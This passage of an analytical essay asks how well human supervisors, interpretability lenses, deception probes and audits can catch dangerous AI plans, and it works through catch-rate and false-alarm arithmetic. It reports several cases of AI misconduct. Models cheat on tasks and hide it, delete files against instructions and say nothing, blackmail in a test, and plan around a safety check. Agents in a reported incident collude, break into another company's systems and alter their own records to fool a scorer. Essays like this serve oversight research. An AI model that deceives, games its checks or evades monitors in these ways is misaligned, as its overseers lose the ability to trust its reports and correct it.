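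In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such features come from. They used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after training on misaligned examples. The training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people use to make a model break its rules. It weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave at rates of up to 62% and nearly restored normal behavior in misaligned models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

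These models seem to have learned their idea of a villain from human writing, before any misaligned training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant part of the activations from a model with no misaligned training. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who found that separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. This is weaker evidence of convergence if the models began as copies of one base model, since they would all inherit the direction from it.

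The steering results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because changing the features changed the behaviour in both directions. But researchers had trained these models on bad examples, and having a villainous character is different from planning to deceive a particular person. A system could also do harm while keeping the character of a diligent assistant.

### Harm without an intention to harm

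An agent clearing space on a hospital's server might delete the only copy of some records because it mistakes them for duplicates. It deceives nobody, so there may be no concept of deception to find. Because the agent has no reason to hide what it did, many such mistakes are easier to catch in testing. But that helps little if the first serious one happens outside a test and nobody can undo it.

Some harmful acts fall between accident and malice. Anthropic studied several in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing. The researchers took records in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut each record just before the act and had the model continue from there while they added directions for various emotions, derived from stories about characters who feel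 them. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

The same pattern appeared without any intervention. Positive emotion directions were more active before destructive acts than at similar points where the model stopped to think, so a supervisor watching for hostility would have been looking for the wrong thing. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, in which the behaviour was more pronounced.

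### Habits and the workspace

A system may also deceive out of trained habit, without an explicit concept of deception. An experienced typist can hit the letter B without being able to say where it is on the keyboard. If training often rewards misleading reports, a system might likewise produce them without representing what anyone believes. One objection is that habits work only in familiar conditions, and that deceiving a particular person about something new takes thought. But a very simple habit, such as reporting success whatever happened, would still work almost everywhere.

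The reply also assumes that such thought uses explicit concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested something close to this in Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final layer at that position and later ones. It averages the effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

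$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those these activations tend to make the model output, on average across many contexts.

Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at the same time.

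The lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would show human words even if the model used alien concepts. Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

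In 90 questions with a similar hidden step, the researchers divided the representation of the unspoken concept into a part inside the workspace and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the workspace redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they prevented it from affecting the workspace. Suppressing the ten strongest workspace directions at each position left Sonnet 4.5 about as good as before at classifying text and answering multiple-choice questions. But in the strongest version of this test, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

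Other skills don't need the workspace, even when they use the same information as skills that do. To continue a passage with lines of equal width, Claude has to keep track of how long each line is. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the workspace, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

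The workspace therefore seems close to necessary for two-step questions in these models, but it is less clear that every deliberate plan needs it. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the workspace, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing as processing that doesn't depend on it. Deliberate reasoning would then always use the workspace, but only because any plan formed elsewhere would count as automatic, so the definition would not help a supervisor. They decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the workspace, and they warn that misbehaviour might bypass it after enough reinforcement. The evidence better supports the claim that dangerous plans usually use the workspace than the claim that they must.

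Most of this evidence comes from one company's models, though it has received some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither tests whether deceptive plans need the workspace.

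In two deliberately misaligned models, a trained disposition left an explicit trace. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of its responses, while almost none appeared with a normal model. The other had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", although an older version of the lens found neither word.

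But in both cases, training had given the model explicit information about the misbehaviour. The first model read documents about cheating before it practised any, and the deception words had already appeared by then. A habit that develops through reward alone might not produce such words. A supervisor also can't tell from the words whether a model has learned to cheat or has only read about cheating.

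### The same concepts in harmless thought

A fraud investigator thinks about deception as much as a fraudster does. The word "fake" appeared in several of Gurnee and colleagues' readings, for different reasons. In one test, Claude read emails that would have let it blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and "fake" apparently marked the scenario as artificial. In another, it appeared while Claude was reading false search results that someone else had written. Claude was the deceiver only in a third test, where it was about to invent a software bug and present it as real.

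Suppressing the word can even do harm. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar concepts. Recognising that the scenario was artificial had helped to prevent the blackmail.

A supervisor may not be able to resolve the ambiguity by looking at the other active concepts, because the lens lists them without showing how they relate to each other. For example, "supervisor", "false" and "tell" could belong to a plan to tell the supervisor something false, or to a plan to tell her that something is false.

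Anthropic met the same problem when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. It chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged records in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. It then discarded groups of records in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. This monitoring flagged the first two episodes below, and the others come from separate investigations in the same system card:

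| What the model did | Relevant SAE features |
|---|---|
| Searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored | Strategic manipulation |
| Emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Wrote a database query that was accidentally too broad and exposed the answer to its task | None of concern |
| Used the exposed answer and hid that it had seen it | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |
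| Deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify test files, and didn't report it | Self-aware rule-breaking, but none for awareness of a grader |

The database episode is the most informative because it includes both an accident and a deception. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed when the model began to hide what it knew. This is what we would expect if deliberate deception uses recognisable concepts.

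The file search is weaker evidence. Anthropic found this case because the manipulation feature was active, so it can't show how often a model misbehaves when no such feature is active. The emptied files show that even a feature for guilt can be active when a model solves a task validly.

The deleted test file shows that a dictionary can miss a relevant concept. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions mentioned a grader for about 10% of the text, though no SAE feature represented one. The verbaliser can invent details, but Anthropic trusts it here because the descriptions were consistent, and suspects the dictionary was too small to include the concept.

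An active feature also doesn't show that a model regards its action as wrong. In one episode, a safety check blocked the model, and it planned a way around the check. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser described the model as treating its plan as legitimate.

Steering makes the interpretation even harder. In another episode, the model was searching for login credentials it lacked. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search, apparently because the idea of searching no longer came up. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused to continue. The concept of a forbidden act seems to be involved in both committing the act and refusing to. However accurate a probe for that concept was, a supervisor would still have to find out which the model was doing.

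### Harm in variables that nobody can interpret

A supervisor might recognise every social concept in a plan and still miss the part that causes harm. Suppose a system designs a medicine, and chemists have no name for the relationship between three quantities that determines whether it is poisonous. The system's representations of doctors and patients could still look ordinary.

If the system predicts that doctors would object to the poisoning, it has to keep them from finding out, and signs of concealment could alert the supervisor to a danger she can't describe. But if nobody else understands the danger, the system has nothing to conceal.

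A supervisor might also look at the wrong time. A system might use the concept of a doctor's suspicion when it chooses what kind of design to look for, then spend hours on calculations that involve only the three quantities. A supervisor who examined those calculations would find no sign of the original purpose.

She could ask the system why it chose the design. To answer deceptively, it would again have to consider what she believes. The experiment on line lengths gives some reason to expect that a question can bring information into the workspace, since the numbers appeared there only when the task required them. But Claude was using the line length throughout, while a system that no longer represents its original purpose may have no information about that purpose for a question to bring in.

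Even if the system does represent the dangerous relationship when she asks, the Jacobian lens may not show it clearly, because the relationship has no name. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found readings they couldn't interpret. These might be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise. A supervisor can't tell these apart by looking for familiar words.

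### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and on about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

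The agents wanted to know how the automated scorer worked, and hoped to find other test runs at Hugging Face that showed this. METR concludes that understanding the scorer seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers.

"Scorer" is an ordinary concept. An agent may think about how a test will be scored for the same reason a student does before an exam, and most such thoughts are harmless, so a monitor that flagged every mention of a scorer would raise far too many false alarms. Monitoring for the wish to hurt people instead might have raised no alarm at all, because the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of trying to pass a test.

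According to METR, the agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Although the agents' main motive was ordinary, their reasoning contained signs of rule-breaking that monitors could have detected.

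At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample also showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning was always about misleading the automated scorer, not people. A monitor that checked only for plans to deceive a human supervisor could have missed this.

The agents seem to have worked out this deception by predicting what a checker would do, as the first premise would suggest. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents were responding only to their own idea of the scorer.

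They also developed their own vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify it. Someone searching for familiar words about cheating could have missed the term, but METR worked out what it meant. The label was new, but people could learn the concept because it was built from familiar parts.

METR's evidence comes from what the agents wrote, so it can't show whether the same concepts would have been visible in their activations. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. They didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know whether the agents were so interested in this scorer because they already had a habit of gaming scorers.

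The incident also shows a limit of the second premise. The agents expected a language model to read their records. Because a language model judges text in roughly human terms, they needed human concepts such as "legitimate" to predict its verdict. If a simpler scorer only compared two numbers, a system could learn to satisfy it without modelling anyone's beliefs, and without any concept of deception that a supervisor would recognise.

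## How much a supervisor catches with partial overlap

A supervisor can catch a dangerous plan without understanding all of it if she recognises one step, such as hiding a fact from her. How many dangerous plans she catches depends on how often she notices such steps and how many plans have none. Checking for these steps is less useful if a lot of harmless work looks the same to her.

### The chance of at least one flag

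Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps and a monitor flags each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

so a monitor that misses 70% of dangerous steps still catches 97% of dangerous plans. Now suppose that 20% of dangerous plans use only concepts the supervisor can't read, and never raise a flag. The overall rate falls to $0.8 \times 0.97$, or about 78%. Checking twenty steps instead of ten raises it only to 79.9%. A different kind of check could do better. If it caught half of the plans that the monitor can't read, the total would rise to about 88%.

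All of these inputs are invented, and the 97% depends much more on the assumption of independence than on the 0.3. At a rate of 0.2 per step, the monitor would still catch 89% of plans. But if the rate were 0.3 and the monitor always flagged either all ten steps of a plan or none, it would catch only 30%. If each step had a 0.6 chance of being flagged in half of the plans and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 0.3, but the monitor would catch 50%. Independence is doubtful because the steps of a plan share a subject and a purpose, so a supervisor who lacks the concept that makes step one dangerous may well lack it at step six too.

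The 78% also depends on the 20%, which is very hard to estimate because someone would have to identify dangerous plans that the supervisor can't read.

### Eight caught among a thousand false alarms

Suppose an AI system carries out a million tasks, of which 10 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At a detection rate of 78%, it catches about 8 dangerous tasks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged task in 130 is dangerous. If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, the supervisor spends about 250 hours to find eight dangerous tasks. That may be well worth it if the tasks could be catastrophic, but investigating flags this way won't work if she has to decide within seconds.

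The 1,000 false alarms result from the false-alarm rate and the amount of harmless work, so a perfect detection rate would not reduce them. It would only raise the number of catches from 8 to 10. The number of catches also depends on how common dangerous tasks are. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless tasks, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct, so a good result on such a test can be very misleading about ordinary use.

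It also matters whether the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to a whole task or to each step. If it applies to each step, a harmless ten-step task has ten chances to raise a false alarm, and there would be about 10,000 false alarms. Investigating only tasks with at least two flags would cut these to about 45 and still catch 85% of the dangerous plans the supervisor can read. But this again assumes that flags at different steps are independent, and a request for help with a novel about fraud might raise a false alarm at every step.

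### Probes trained on simple lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same reply in both cases, such as the beginning of a sentence about blue whales. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Because the replies are identical, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

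The tests used more elaborate situations. In one, a model playing a trading bot could trade on inside information and then had to report to its boss. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, was above 0.96.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. With the discrepancy corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. If 10 of a million tasks were dangerous, the correction would lower the number caught from about 10 to about 7, with about 10,000 false alarms in both cases.

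It is still impressive that a probe trained on one-line facts worked at all on insider trading. But the researchers chose both scenarios, and people have familiar concepts for both, so the tests don't show whether the probe would detect deception for a purpose nobody had thought of.

### Transfer to other kinds of lying

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged only 0.689 across ten sets of examples. On one set, where models under pressure contradicted facts they knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Two other studies also found large drops, one with linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) and one with Gemma 3 models trained to answer whether they had lied (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026).

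| Study | AUROC after training on the same kind of lie | AUROC after training on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | At least 0.993 on nine of ten sets | 0.689 on average |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Above 0.95 | As low as 0.28 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

The scores for familiar kinds of lie suggest that the activations usually contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So a general direction for truthfulness seems to exist, but examples of one kind of lie aren't enough to find it. A supervisor could share the concept of deception with a model and still have a probe that detects something narrower.

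High scores can also come from the wording of the examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to detect the game rather than the lying. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

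One remedy is to match the probe to the type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, exaggeration and concealment. The best of the resulting probes for each set averaged 0.797. They chose each one after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. But tests on synthetic data suggest that matching helps when the type is known beforehand.

Another remedy uses human concepts to choose which parts of the model's activations the probe uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the training activations of Llama 3.1 8B into their main directions of variation. A language model compared the examples at both ends of each direction and judged whether they differed in deception generally or only in some detail of the training set. On insider-trading reports, using only the most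 promising directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test material, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. This is modest evidence that people can describe the part of the representation that transfers.

The results were worse for models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning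 scored 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

In the tests with prompts, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models. Cooney and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful alongside other evidence, but that they can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Why detectors are hard to evaluate

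To measure error rates, researchers need examples that they know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are lacking for strategic deception. An apparent example may be something else:

- **A reflex.** The model may mislead out of trained habit, like a dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play.
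- **Roleplay.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret agent who has to reassure the President about a security breach, wrote its answer like a scene from a novel. It may not have been trying to fool anyone.
- **A changed belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to talk out of this. It may have come to believe it, in which case it wasn't lying.

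Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model check their labels, about a quarter changed. A detector's low score in the results above could therefore mean that it missed lies or that some statements labeled as lies weren't lies.

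Labeling errors also limit how low a false-alarm rate researchers can establish. If 1% of the examples labeled honest are lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the example of a million tasks. Even with perfect labels, researchers would need to test a detector on about 3,000 harmless cases and see no false alarms to be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.1%.

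Written reasoning can help with labelling, because a model's intent to deceive is less doubtful when the model has written it down. But Smith and colleagues point out that a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting the written statement rather than the intent. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity, which is that researchers can prove a model holds a hidden belief only if they already have some way to detect it. Their tests therefore leave out beliefs that nobody can read in any setting, which are the ones behind the invented 20%.

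Even with better labels, a general deception detector might not be possible, because it also needs deceptive cases to have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues draw an analogy with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. Deception could likewise be a pattern that people recognise in a system's behaviour, with no single representation behind it. Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible for language models.

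### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit is a fuller test of supervision than a probe, because an auditor can investigate a model for days and use several methods. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

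Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives the same problem to AI agents, and reports that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to solving it. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would be enough to include a success 43% of the time, so the agents probably repeated each other's mistakes, or the pooling lost some correct answers. Anthropic also used this problem while developing the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

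Access to a model's internals was less useful in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

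These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the hidden behaviours and tools were different, and the AuditBench agent couldn't search the training data. AuditBench also shows that an auditor can have readable evidence and fail to use it. One model hid that it solved impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder gave a good clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour.

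False alarms were the main problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The auditors missed one of these and wrongly suspected all three harmless models, so they were right about only one of the five. Probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models but also reacted to harmless quirks. When the auditors could train the models, training on one correctly answered test question was enough to restore the hidden ability. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A supervisor could use the same training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it.

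An audit of models that concealed less went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly distinguished all three from two harmless models within two hours. The agent's overall report and scores revealed only one of the three. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost in summaries and averages over thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

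In all of these audits, researchers planted a behaviour that people already had words for, such as flattery, sabotage or cheating on a test. The same is true of most of the lies used to test probes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* notes that most of the lies in a 2026 lie-detection contest were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) requires examples of the unwanted behaviour. The tests therefore give some evidence about how often supervisors notice a familiar kind of danger, which corresponds to the 0.3, but almost none about the 20%.

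### One alien concept or one readable step

Some people argue that even a small share of alien concepts is enough to keep a human supervisor from fully understanding a system's plans. Suppose that 5% of a system's concepts are alien and a plan uses 20 concepts chosen at random. The chance that the supervisor understands all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If a third of the concepts are alien, the chance is 0.03%. Others reply that she needs to understand only one of the plan's concepts to raise the alarm. Even if half of the system's concepts are alien, the chance that she understands none of the 20 is about one in a million.

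Both calculations are correct, because a supervisor must read all of a plan's concepts to understand it and needs to read only one to raise an alarm. But most readable concepts would not alarm anyone. "Open a file", for example, appears in many harmless tasks. Catching a dangerous plan therefore depends on whether the supervisor can read the concepts that distinguish it from ordinary work.

Suppose only two of the 20 concepts do this, and 5% of concepts are alien. If the two are alien independently of each other, she misses both in 0.25% of plans. If they are always both readable or both alien, she misses both in 5%. She could miss both much more often if alien concepts are concentrated among a system's reasons for acting, as Yudkowsky's view of reflective concepts suggests. She could miss both less often in plans that depend on deceiving people, because the system then has to model what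 those people believe. The claim that one readable step is enough is therefore most convincing for deceptive plans.

Limited understanding becomes a problem again after tasks are flagged. One readable step can be enough to flag a task, but the supervisor then has to work out which eight of the roughly 1,008 flagged tasks are dangerous. She may need to understand much more of each plan to do that. The sandbagging auditors had plenty of suspicious evidence but couldn't tell what it meant.

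Blocking every flagged task would avoid the problem but lose about 0.1% of the system's work, possibly including some of its most original ideas. It would stop about eight of the ten dangerous plans, and the other two would go ahead unflagged.
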